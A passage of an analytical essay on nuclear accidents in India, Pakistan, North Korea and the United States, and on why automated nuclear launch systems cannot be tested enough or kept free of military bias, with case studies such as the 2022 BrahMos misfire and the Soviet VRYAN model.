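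This was a serious lapse, and India's government treated it as one. Its lawyer told the court in 2023 that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", The Wire reported. India and Pakistan had agreed in 2005 to warn each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. Pakistan complained that India had not promptly told it what had happened. A single missile without a warhead was unlikely to look like the start of a war in peacetime, but Pakistani officers might have taken it for one during a crisis.

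India's inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024). Within a week of the launch, the defence minister told parliament that the government was reviewing its procedures for operating, maintaining and inspecting such weapons. Many armed forces would have done less. But the inquiry was internal, and India rejected Pakistan's request for a joint one. A commentary in The Quint objected that an inquiry panel can attribute blame but only a court martial can sentence an officer. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, accused the air force of releasing selected information about the crew while the dismissed officer was arguing in court that the air force had blamed him unfairly.

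A Pakistani think tank has an interest in making India look careless, but Sagan predicted this kind of outcome in his chapter two decades earlier. He argued that senior officers have good reason to blame people at lower levels, since this clears the leadership and firing an operator is usually easier than changing a bad procedure. Operators who understand this stop reporting their mistakes. Dismissing three officers may make other crews more careful about unplugging cables, but it may also make them less likely to report the next time they forget.

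The main protection against the accident was a gap in the circuit that the crew should have created by hand before moving the missile. A missile that a machine can fire within minutes has to stay connected whenever the system is on, so even a perfectly disciplined crew could not use this protection.

### A helicopter and an airliner

Two earlier accidents happened in crises, when people had only seconds to decide. On 27 February 2019, a day after India had bombed a target inside Pakistan, Pakistani aircraft were carrying out a retaliatory raid near the line that divides Kashmir. Indian air defence crews at Srinagar saw an unidentified object approaching and fired a missile at it. The object was an Indian Mi-17 helicopter, and the missile killed all six people on board and a civilian on the ground.

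The inquiry blamed poor communication and breaches of procedure. The helicopter's transponder, which identifies an aircraft to friendly forces, was switched off. In October 2019 the new head of the air force called the shooting a "big mistake" and announced action against the officers responsible. A court martial in 2023 recommended dismissing the base's chief operations officer. India investigated the accident and punished people for it, but took more than seven months to admit publicly what had happened, and held a general election during that time.

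Iran doesn't have nuclear weapons, but its worst recent air defence accident is a useful case because investigators reconstructed it in detail. On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to civilian flights. A Revolutionary Guards crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

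Iran's final report in 2021 attributed the error to a mobile air defence unit that had moved without realigning its equipment to north. Its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message didn't reach the coordination centre. He fired even though the rules didn't allow him to do so without an order. A Canadian government team found no sign that the attack was planned, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made it possible. An Iranian court later sentenced the unit's commander to at least ten years in prison and nine other members of the armed forces to much less. Many of the victims' families considered the trial a sham.

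A machine might not have done better than the operator. If it had been programmed to treat silence as "do not fire", it would have followed that rule. But an automated retaliation system may instead treat silence as evidence that the leaders are dead. A machine would also have had the same misaligned bearings, because somebody had forgotten to reset them.

Experienced nuclear powers make these mistakes too. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the Tornado's identification equipment was apparently not working. The incident closely resembles the Srinagar shooting, but it involved two of the oldest nuclear powers.

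### North Korea's destroyer, 2025

On 21 May 2025 North Korea tried to launch a 5,000-ton destroyer sideways into the harbour at Chongjin while Kim Jong Un watched. The stern slid off first and the ship tipped over, with its bow still stuck on the slipway. State media reported the failure the next day. Kim called it a criminal act caused by carelessness and "unscientific empiricism", and demanded that workers restore the ship before a party meeting in late June.

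The authorities detained several people, including the shipyard's manager, its chief engineer and a deputy director of the party's munitions department. Workers refloated the ship, and North Korea launched it again on 12 June, about three weeks after the accident.

The way the leadership dealt with the failed ship launch may carry over to nuclear weapons, though launching a ship has little in common with looking after a warhead and different people do the two jobs. Kim declared the failure a crime before any investigation had finished, and set a deadline that left engineers little time to look for hidden damage. That is the opposite of what high reliability theory advises. An engineer who doubts that North Korea's nuclear command network is ready has seen what happens to people who disappoint Kim, and might work harder or keep quiet as a result.

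### Kirana Hills, disclosed in 2026

The most recent case comes from the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India struck the Pakistani air base at Sargodha. Rumours spread that it had also hit the nearby Kirana Hills, a site linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but the Indian Air Force denied targeting the site.

In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior military officer during the conflict, said that an Indian weapon may have hit the Kirana Hills by accident. It was a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles while it searches for a target. This kind looks for radars and comes down if it can't find one, according to The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Op Sindoor Drone Hit Pak's Kirana Hills by Accident* reports that the drone ran out of fuel and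 fell about ten kilometres from Sargodha.

Pakistan rejected this account. Its Foreign Office said that the conflict had compromised no strategic assets or sensitive infrastructure, according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026). The aviation historian Tom Cooper instead believes that India struck the hills deliberately and forced Pakistan to seek a ceasefire, as Sharma (2026) reported in the Free Press Journal. Each government has a motive for its story, since Pakistan does not want to look vulnerable and India promised in 1988 not to attack Pakistani nuclear installations. Chauhan's version is the most specific, and he gained little by volunteering it, but he said only that it may have happened.

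If he is right, a machine that chooses its own targets hit a site where one of two warring nuclear states may keep nuclear weapons. On his account, it searched, found nothing and descended as designed, so it need not have malfunctioned. Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026) reported that V. P. Malik, a former Indian army chief, also called the strike inadvertent and warned that escalation could get harder to control in future. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* is harsher, treating the episode as an example of the danger of inadvertent nuclear escalation when a military presents its missteps as controlled successes. There is no sign of a public inquiry like the one in 2022.

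After the conflict, in August 2025, Pakistan's government announced a new rocket force for conventional missiles. Many of Pakistan's missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, so an enemy who saw one coming could not tell which it carried. Chauhan, an Indian general, told The Week (2026) that Pakistan had "recognised that ambiguity as a mistake" and created the force to separate the two roles. Pakistan may also have wanted more conventional missiles. But Chauhan's account is better evidence than Pakistan's own assurances, because he is crediting the other side with learning from a dangerous practice.

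### Six missing warheads, 2007

On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The missiles were being retired and should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried real nuclear ones. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana the next day, and stood there for hours more. Nobody at Minot realized the warheads were missing, and they were outside proper custody for about 36 hours before a crew at Barksdale noticed them.

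Several checks failed. The staff at the storage site picked the wrong set of missiles and did not inspect them, the crew that towed them did not verify them, and a member of the bomber's crew examined only the missiles on one wing, which carried dummy warheads. This resembles the social shirking that Sagan described. The nuclear warheads were not armed, so there was almost no risk of a nuclear explosion, but a crash could have scattered plutonium.

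The air force relieved several commanders and suspended dozens of staff from nuclear work. Outside reviewers blamed a long decline in the service's attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Then in March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that it had mistakenly sent Taiwan fuses for nuclear missiles in 2006. That June, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the air force's two most senior leaders, who ranked much higher than anyone punished in India in 2022.

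The United States had money, coded locks, personnel screening and 62 years of experience when the 2007 incident occurred, which suggests that countries do not simply get safer as they gain experience. The benefits of experience can fade when the work becomes dull and promotions go to people in other jobs. In India and Pakistan, nuclear weapons are recent and central to national defence, so personnel there may pay closer attention to them than American airmen did in 2007.

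### What a fair comparison would need

We know about many of these accidents because governments couldn't hide them.

| Incident | Time until officials admitted it | Could they have kept it secret? |
|---|---|---|
| US warheads, 2007 | About a week | Possibly; someone told a newspaper |
| Indian helicopter, 2019 | Over seven months | The cause, but not the crash |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Three days | Not for long; there was video of a missile |
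| Indian missile, 2022 | Two days | No; it landed in Pakistan |
| North Korean destroyer, 2025 | One day | No; satellites could photograph it |
| Kirana Hills, 2025 | About fifteen months, and still disputed | For a time |

An accident inside a Pakistani or North Korean warhead store would leave no wreckage in another country, so outsiders might never learn of it. Even in India, the navy has not published an account of an accident that newspapers reported in 2018, in which someone left a hatch open and water flooded into the country's first ballistic missile submarine, putting it out of service for months. Sagan could write about American near-accidents only because archives had released the documents, often decades later, so an equally careless country with closed archives would appear safer.

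The number of accidents also depends on how often a state operates its weapons. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, far more than any new nuclear state has admitted. But for much of that time American bombers routinely flew with hydrogen bombs on board, which as far as anyone knows India and Pakistan have never done.

The answer depends heavily on these adjustments. Suppose an old nuclear state has moved its weapons 20,000 times with 40 known accidents, and a new one has moved its weapons 500 times with two.

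| | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Known accidents | 40 | 2 |
| Known accidents per 1,000 moves | 2 | 4 |
| Share of accidents that become known (a guess) | 80 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Estimated accidents per 1,000 moves | 2.5 | 16 |

The new state has had one-twentieth as many known accidents as the old one, but twice as many per move. After an allowance for secrecy, its accident rate appears more than six times as high. That last figure rests on a guess about hidden accidents, and two known accidents are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the new state were exactly as safe as the old one and hid nothing, it would still have two or more accidents in 500 moves about a third of the time by chance.

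The comparison also depends on how long each state has had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998, so by 2026 they had been declared nuclear powers for 28 years. The United States reached that point in 1973. By then, one American bomber had broken up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs aboard in 1961, another had dropped four on and around a Spanish village after a collision in 1966, and a third had crashed near Thule. India and Pakistan's known safety record is better than the American record over the same length of time, partly because they have benefited from what the Americans learned and partly because they have kept most of their weapons in storage.

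### Is it a double standard?

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thinks Western experts ask these questions of the wrong people. In *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (2006), he argues that American officials, scientists and journalists, both liberal and conservative, assume that "we" can be trusted with nuclear weapons and "they" cannot. He quotes Kenneth Adelman, an official in the Reagan administration, on the danger from "some miserable Third World country". Even Hans Bethe, a physicist who campaigned for disarmament, thought "more responsible countries" needed the bomb to deter the others. Gusterson calls this a form of orientalism, the literary scholar Edward Said's term for the Western habit of imagining the East as its irrational and undisciplined opposite. He had been making this argument since at least 1991, when he wrote in *Orientalism and the Arms Race* that people reveal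 most about themselves when they speak about others.

Gusterson criticizes the usual point about distance by noting that Washington and Moscow had half an hour of warning only against missiles launched from each other's territory. Submarines and the Jupiter missiles that the United States placed in Turkey could strike from much closer. More accurate missiles with several warheads each then gave both sides a reason to fire before losing their own missiles. He therefore finds it odd to call deterrence stable in the West and unstable in South Asia.

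Sagan acknowledged in his chapter that submarines had cut the superpowers' warning time to less than ten minutes in the 1970s. But by then the superpowers had managed nuclear weapons for many years, whereas India and Pakistan started with very little warning time. That was a fair reply when he wrote it. It is weaker now that both countries have had almost three decades to adapt, although the short distance between their capitals still limits their warning time.

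Sagan has a good defence against the wider charge, because his theory began with American failures. He thought India and Pakistan faced a dangerous future "because they have become like other nuclear powers". In *A Limit to Safety*, Borrie (2014) also treats some accident risks as endemic to hazardous technologies, from spaceflight and chemical plants to nuclear launch systems, so neither argument depends on newer nuclear states being careless.

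Sagan treated the United States as a "tough test" and inferred that other countries would do worse. The double-standard critique weakens that inference more than it weakens arguments based on poverty, secrecy and unrest. Those conditions can be checked, and they vary among the new nuclear states. Israel, for example, is rich, India is fairly open, and North Korea is neither. Applying the same checks to every country would also mean counting Russian secrecy and American complacency. Gusterson gives reasons to distrust the American record but no evidence that Pakistan's weapons are safe. If he is right about American accidents, that adds a reason to oppose an automated launch system in the United States without weakening the case against one in Pakistan.

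## Can a small nuclear power test such a system enough?

A small nuclear power probably can't test such a system enough, and neither can a large one. It would take thousands of realistic trials to show by testing alone that an automated launch system would almost never fire by mistake, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear attack realistically. The United States has much better evidence than India, Pakistan or North Korea that its missiles fly, but missiles are easier to test than an automated system for deciding when to launch them.

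### What there is to test

A crew can test a missile in a real flight by firing it without a nuclear warhead and seeing where it lands. Each test uses up a missile.

Only a nuclear explosion tests a complete warhead. North Korea has carried out six such tests, the last in September 2017. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an American intelligence assessment that North Korea has restored its test site and could carry out a seventh test whenever it chose. India and Pakistan last tested warheads in 1998.

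Communications links are the easiest part to test, since operators can send test messages all day. But these tests can cause false alarms, as in June 1980, when one at NORAD began with a fault in a routine test message.

The whole chain from sensor to launch is the hardest to test. A full trial of a system like Perimeter would need a nuclear explosion on the country's own soil, a loss of contact with the government, and a real launch, so engineers have to simulate the first two and prevent the third. Feeding invented readings into the computer leaves the sensors untested, and disconnecting the missiles leaves the final link untested. If the missiles stay connected, a mistake during the test could start a war.

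A large rehearsal can also alarm neighbouring countries. Leaders go to their bunkers, radio traffic changes and missile trucks leave their garrisons, much as they would before an attack. India's Brasstacks exercise alarmed Pakistan in 1986–87 even though it included no nuclear rehearsal.

India and Pakistan have tried to make their missile tests less alarming. Their 2005 agreement on advance warning also bars them from launching ballistic missiles within 40 kilometres of the border or aiming them to land within 75 kilometres of it, according to Cotton and Pellegrino, in *Cruising for a Bruising*. India fires most of its test missiles from its east coast into the Bay of Bengal, on the far side of the country from Pakistan. Both countries tested missiles during their 2001–02 standoff, but Cotton and Pellegrino found that they had since avoided doing so in crises. But on 3 May 2025, during another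 crisis, Pakistan fired a short-range Abdali missile, its first test of that missile since 2013, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*. A crisis is the most realistic time to test a system built for crises, but it is also when a test is most likely to look like an attack.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has passed *n* trials without a failure. If its chance of failing each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is very small. This approximation is called the "rule of three".

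| Trials without a failure | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

Twenty clean trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in seven. That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower.

If a machine assessed possible threats as often as American officers met to do so around 1980, and misjudged one in a thousand, it would make a grave mistake about once a decade. Showing that its error rate was no higher than that would take about 3,000 trials without an error, or 58 years of weekly exercises. Showing that it would make such a mistake only once a century would take about 30,000 trials.

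These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that test cases must be statistically representative of what a program will encounter in operation. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

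Military tests are usually much more orderly than war. According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *GT 255* (2026), planners scheduled the March 2026 test of an American Minuteman III intercontinental missile years ahead, and several government bodies spent months preparing for it. In a war, the crews may be exhausted and the cables cut. The equipment may also be newly moved and misaligned, as the Iranian battery that shot down Flight PS752 was.

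Suppose a state's drills never include an earthquake or an air raid near the capital, but one real crisis in twenty does, and the machine would launch by mistake in half of those cases. After 3,000 drills without a mistaken launch, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the rate of such launches, but the actual rate in real crises would be 2.5 per cent. Another 3,000 drills of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Even many repetitions of one script with one crew may add very little information.

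### Software that nobody can test enough

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between systems that control something continuously, for which engineers count failures per hour, and systems that wait for an emergency, for which engineers estimate the chance of failure when the system is needed. An automated retaliation system belongs to both groups. It must launch when its leaders are dead, and it must not launch at any other time while switched on. These are the "always" and "never" requirements of the always/never dilemma. The "never" requirement needs far more testing because the system decides whether to launch each time it reads its sensors.

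Civil aviation shows how long it can take to test a system that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If the system just met this standard, engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

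Separate teams could write several versions of the program and let the versions vote, but the versions often share errors because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than they would have if the versions failed independently. Rare shared errors are also hard to find by testing, since engineers could run a system for a century and easily miss an error that occurs once in ten million hours.

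Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about a program known only to have run without failure for a time *t*₀. On their assumptions, its chance of running for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A launch system that had run perfectly for a month would therefore have only an even chance of running through a month-long crisis without failure. After a perfect year, its chance of failing during that month would still be nearly 8 per cent. The calculation is pessimistic because engineers usually know something about a program besides its test record, but they would need very strong additional evidence to justify much more confidence.

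Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system whose average time between failures grew from 289 to 1,054 units as engineers removed faults. This was less than a fourfold improvement, but the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Each repair could introduce a new fault, so a cautious engineer would want a long run without failures after every change.

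These limits apply to rich countries too. The United States could afford more tests than Pakistan, but not enough to demonstrate an extremely low rate of mistaken launches. Littlewood and Strigini report that under guidelines for Britain's nuclear power industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. They also observe that armed forces often accept lower safety standards than civilians do for similar systems, because they want advanced technology to protect them from the enemy.

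### The missile tests

The older powers have a clear lead in testing missiles. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told Congress that the US Navy had successfully flown its Trident II submarine missile 197 times. The navy reached that total in September 2025 with four launches in five days (U.S. Navy, 2025). The US Air Force has carried out more than 300 tests like its Minuteman launch of March 2026, and still fires two or three of these missiles a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Strike Command Launches Minuteman ICBM Test* (2026).

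Pakistan's test record is thinner for each type of missile. Kristensen and colleagues count 15 reported tests of the short-range Nasr and at least seven of the air-launched Ra'ad. India has flown its longest-range missile, the Agni-V, about ten times since 2012. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the March 2024 flight reportedly carried several re-entry vehicles, so it was partly a test of something new.

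| Missile | Known flights | Upper bound on the failure rate if every flight had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (United States) | Over 300 | 1 per cent |
| Trident II (United States) | 197 successes | 1.5 per cent |
| Nasr (Pakistan) | 15 | 18 per cent |
| Agni-V (India) | About 10 | 26 per cent |
| Ra'ad (Pakistan) | At least 7 | 35 per cent |

The last column is a best case. For instance, the Trident total leaves out failed launches, including two British ones in 2016 and 2024.

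North Korea has launched more than 300 missiles since 1984, more than 272 of them between 2012 and 2025, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), updated in January 2026. That is about the same as the American Minuteman total, but the North Korean launches involved many different missiles. If they were spread evenly over fifteen types, each type would have flown only about twenty times. Some launches were also drills or political signals, from which engineers may have learned less.

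North Korea's missiles have become more reliable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts their failure rate at about 50 per cent up to 1994, 23 per cent from then until 2011, and 15 per cent from 2011 to 2023. Yang's *76% Success Rate North Missile... Where Did It Get the Technology From?* reports a 2022 count of 156 successes in 204 launches since 1984. But long experience doesn't guarantee success. Kristensen and Korda report that most test launches of Russia's new Sarmat missile have failed, and that one in 2025 badly damaged its launch site.

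These records are better evidence about whether missiles will work when ordered ("always") than about whether they will be launched without a valid order ("never"). A missile that breaks up after take-off weakens retaliation, but its failure is little evidence of whether a computer would order a launch by mistake. Unreliable missiles might still affect the computer indirectly, if a government that expects many to fail chooses a more sensitive trigger so that it can launch them before an attack destroys any.

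Exercises are more relevant, but fewer figures on them are public. In the American test of March 2026, operators from all three Minuteman wings started the launch, so it tested people as well as a missile. Pakistan said that its August 2024 launch of a Shaheen-II missile was partly to train troops, and in 2019 it fired a Ghaznavi missile at night. None of these launches began with a sensor detecting an attack. North Korea has publicised about three command drills. Even if each had rehearsed the whole command chain flawlessly, they would not rule out a failure rate of up to 63 per cent.

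### What secrecy and sanctions take away

The rule of three requires an accurate count of failures, which outsiders can't always get. NTI's *The CNS North Korea Missile Test Database* warns that reports usually conflict after a North Korean launch. In January 2025, for example, North Korea claimed that a new weapon had manoeuvred successfully in flight, which South Korea and Japan disputed. North Korean engineers presumably knew what had happened, but secrecy keeps foreign specialists from pointing out anything the engineers missed.

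Sanctions can make testing worse. In September 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese company for helping Pakistan obtain test equipment for its Shaheen-III and Ababeel missiles, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The sanctions may be worth it if they delay the missiles, but if Pakistan deploys them anyway, it may know less about their faults.

A state with few warning sensors also has few false alarms to learn from. American engineers could test a new warning program on decades of recordings of sunlight, satellite debris and foreign missile tests. North Korea put its first spy satellite into orbit only in November 2023, and a spy satellite doesn't watch continuously for launches as a warning satellite does. North Korean engineers would have to invent many of their test cases, and they are unlikely to think of something like the sunlit clouds that the Soviet warning system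 mistook for missiles in 1983.

Somebody must then decide whether the system gave the right answer. Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division directs weapon development, operational planning and storage, and controls the movement of nuclear forces, according to a former official there. If it wanted an automated system, it would therefore also run it and probably judge its tests. An American officer who wanted to hide a bad test would have more people to convince, because the air force's testers pass their data to the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and Strategic Command, and GAO can examine military systems from outside, as it did with NORAD's computers. Some American checks are internal too, however. Wolfe assured Congress that the navy "regularly evaluates itself" against nuclear safety standards.

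### Simple rules, simulation and restraint

A defender of small nuclear powers could reply that their launch systems might need much less testing than an airliner's software. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping the number of interacting parts low so that engineers can analyse a system properly. A rule with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 possible combinations, which a technician could test in a day. Engineers can also prove mathematically that a program follows its specification. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that such proofs did not yet give practically complete assurance for any real problem, but the methods have improved greatly since then. In 2009, researchers completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, a small operating-system core.

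This is a good answer to worries about programming errors, but it helps much less when a rule rests on a wrong assumption about the world. The Mars Polar Lander's computer followed its program, and a launch system that classified an earthquake as an attack would be following its program too.

Simulation allows many more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their original message still held, but acknowledged that faster and cheaper computers had made it feasible to run very large numbers of simulated tests. The main doubts had shifted to whether the simulation was accurate and whether the program that checked the results was correct. Suppose engineers run three million simulated crises without a failure, which gives an upper bound of one in a million on the chance of failure per crisis. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they have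 left out something that would cause a mistaken launch in one crisis in ten, the risk from that omission alone is one in a thousand per crisis.

A better method would be to connect the machine to real sensors but not to missiles, and record when it would have fired. This could reveal faults that programmers had not imagined, without risking a launch as long as the missiles stayed disconnected. It would test the machine well on ordinary days but poorly in crises, because crises are rare. India and Pakistan had serious crises in 2001–02, 2008, 2019 and 2025. A machine that had run through all four without a mistake could still have a failure rate of up to 53 per cent per crisis.

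A government can also choose not to field a system it can't test. Littlewood and Strigini list this option, and think that accepting a less certain system should be an openly political decision about risk. India and Pakistan have shown some patience with missiles. India's Agni-I began entering service in 2004 but became operational only in 2007, according to Kristensen and Korda. Pakistan had apparently not deployed the Ra'ad by July 2025, and Kristensen and colleagues think the Shaheen-III probably needs more test flights before it becomes operational.

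Of these replies, only restraint removes the danger that an untested machine will launch by mistake. But India and Pakistan could wait for those missiles because they already had other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. A government that expected an attack on its leaders within days, and had no other way to ensure retaliation, would find it much harder to leave an unproven system switched off.

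## How do military habits and civilian control shape an automated system?

The designers of an automated launch system have to decide what it will treat as an attack, and military habits would push them towards a sensitive trigger. Civilians can correct this if they have the power and knowledge to overrule the designers, but they are little help if they share the designers' fears, as Soviet leaders did in the early 1980s. Officers also like to control their own weapons, so many would refuse to let a machine launch them, but they might still trust a machine's warning too much.

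### From habit to launch rule

Sagan argues that officers tend to think war is inevitable, and so better fought now than later. He recounts that in November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could "guarantee" success in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had "atomic plenty". Sagan's point could apply to a launch system even if none of its designers wanted to strike first.

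The belief that a nuclear war will probably happen later anyway could lower a machine's threshold for launching. If designers think that starting a nuclear war by mistake would be nine times as bad as failing to answer a real attack, they should let the machine launch only when an attack is at least 90 per cent likely. But suppose the officers advising them see an 80 per cent chance that the war will happen later anyway. To those officers, a mistaken launch does harm only in the other 20 per cent of cases, so it is 1.8 times as bad as a missed attack, and the threshold drops to about 64 per cent.

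Assumptions about the enemy matter even more. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the designers put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 100,000, an attack is about 1 per cent likely after an alarm. If they put it at one in 100, the likelihood rises to 91 per cent, enough to pass even the cautious threshold. Designers might never write such figures down, but their fears would influence how strong a shock or how long a silence they chose to count as evidence.

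Expectations also affect which data an organisation collects. In June 1967 the Egyptian air force expected any Israeli attack to come at dawn, so it put its bases on alert and fighters in the air at that hour. Both precautions routinely ended at 7.30 a.m. The Israelis had noticed this and attacked at 7.45, when the aircraft were refuelling and the pilots were at breakfast. A program can have a similar gap if its only categories are "attack" and "no attack", because it cannot register an accident or a strike by a third country.

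Sagan also describes how organisations become fixated on narrow measures of success. A unit that ran an automated launch system could easily measure how quickly test orders reached the missiles, but it would have no comparable figure for mistaken launches avoided. Its commander might win promotion by cutting the time, and a waiting period like the one in the Soviet Perimeter system would seem wasteful.

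Officers prefer offensive, decisive operations, massed force, and standard plans carried out under conditions they control. These preferences could influence what an automated system does by default. A system designed around them might have only one plan, to fire everything. A leader with ten missiles might prefer to fire four and keep six to bargain with, but the system could do that only if someone had programmed a smaller option.

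Waltz doubted that officers are more eager to use force than civilians are. In November 1950, after China entered the Korean War, President Truman's senior military and civilian advisers all opposed using the atomic bomb there. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among the civilians who called for preventive war against the Soviet Union. Sagan accepts that officers and civilians seldom disagreed during major crises, but shows that officers were the most persistent advocates of preventive war in the American government. The difference between crises and calmer times matters for automation because engineers would write a launch rule well before a crisis, when officers might be thinking about the long-term balance of power.

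### VRYAN, a computer model of American intentions

The best historical example of a state building its fears into a computer is VRYAN, a model from the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. The name, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", also referred to a worldwide search for signs of an American first strike. Many writers call the search RYAN.

The model compared Soviet power with American power. It reportedly used 40,000 weighted data points, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. KGB analysts set American power at 100, thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, and regarded 40 as the critical level. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

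The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained a decisive lead. A drop in Soviet currency reserves could therefore make an attack seem closer even if nothing had changed in Washington. Even with accurate data, the score would have been a poor guide to American intentions.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, describes how the search began. In early 1981 the KGB used a computer program to prepare an estimate that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. That May the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Six months later, KGB stations abroad received their first instructions to look for evidence of these preparations. Their reports went into the Politburo's daily briefing books, and in November 1982 Andropov became the Soviet leader.

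The KGB told its agents what to find. They had to make reporting on Western plans for a first strike their "main objective", according to the National Security Archive (2018). The Stasi (1984), East Germany's secret police, stressed the importance of analysing captured documents "from the RYAN perspective" in a note on its talks with the KGB that August. Yuri Shvets, a KGB officer in Washington, recalled that President Reagan's plan for missile defences also "jibed beautifully with the RYAN concept", according to the Nuclear Museum.

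In the same talks, the KGB's Major General Shapkin warned that a large number of suspicious signs could be deceptive, and wanted to list only those that an attack would require. But about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, he pointed out, so an attack might come without many of the expected preparations, and finding few signs was therefore not very reassuring.

The KGB's catalogue *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (November 1984) still ranged from military and political activity to civil defence. A new KGB division had the job of updating the list, analysing the reports and helping to direct the agents, so the people who defined the signs would also judge whether they had appeared.

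Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Fischer concluded that their fear was probably genuine, and the National Security Archive rejects the idea that 1983 was a "non crisis". In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes the common view that Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in November 1983, nearly led to nuclear war. A similarly sceptical 2021 article in War on the Rocks quotes Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, who recalled that Reagan saw the reports as part of a Soviet "war-scare" campaign against new American missiles and his own hard line.

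The Stasi note gives the sceptics some support, because it shows that the KGB was still setting up its special division and revising its indicators nine months after Able Archer. But the programme can be a good example of selective evidence even if war was never close.

There is no evidence that anyone connected VRYAN to weapons or war plans. People decided whether to use force, and they did not attack when VRYAN's score fell to 45. Perimeter would not have reacted to the score, because it needed signs of nuclear explosions. But officials had to switch Perimeter on, and reports like VRYAN's could have made them quicker to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of a similar problem today, in which AI used outside nuclear command gives leaders "false confidence" in what they know.

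VRYAN also weakens the case for civilian control. Sagan wants civilians to restrain soldiers, but the KGB was a civilian-led service under firm Communist Party control, and its chairman was one of the most alarmed people in the government. An outside check would have required someone who had access to the data and no stake in the theory.

### Who would write and check the rules?

No newer nuclear state has published a rule for automated launch, so the best way to judge who would write one is to look at who runs the state's weapons.

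| | Probable authors of the rule | Who could overrule them | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Weapons scientists and the Strategic Forces Command | Elected leaders | Leaders approve a rule they can't evaluate |
| Pakistan | The Strategic Plans Division, led by a general | Mostly other officers | Fear that India is pulling ahead lowers the threshold |
| North Korea | Officials appointed by Kim Jong Un | Kim | A threat to Kim counts as an attack on the country |

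India has the best chance of correcting a military bias, because elected leaders control its armed forces. But Sagan observed that even there, politicians did not thoroughly supervise the nuclear weapons complex. A prime minister could require humans to make every launch decision and still be unable to tell whether a warning program had a sensible threshold. The scientists and officers who could tell might have proposed the program themselves.

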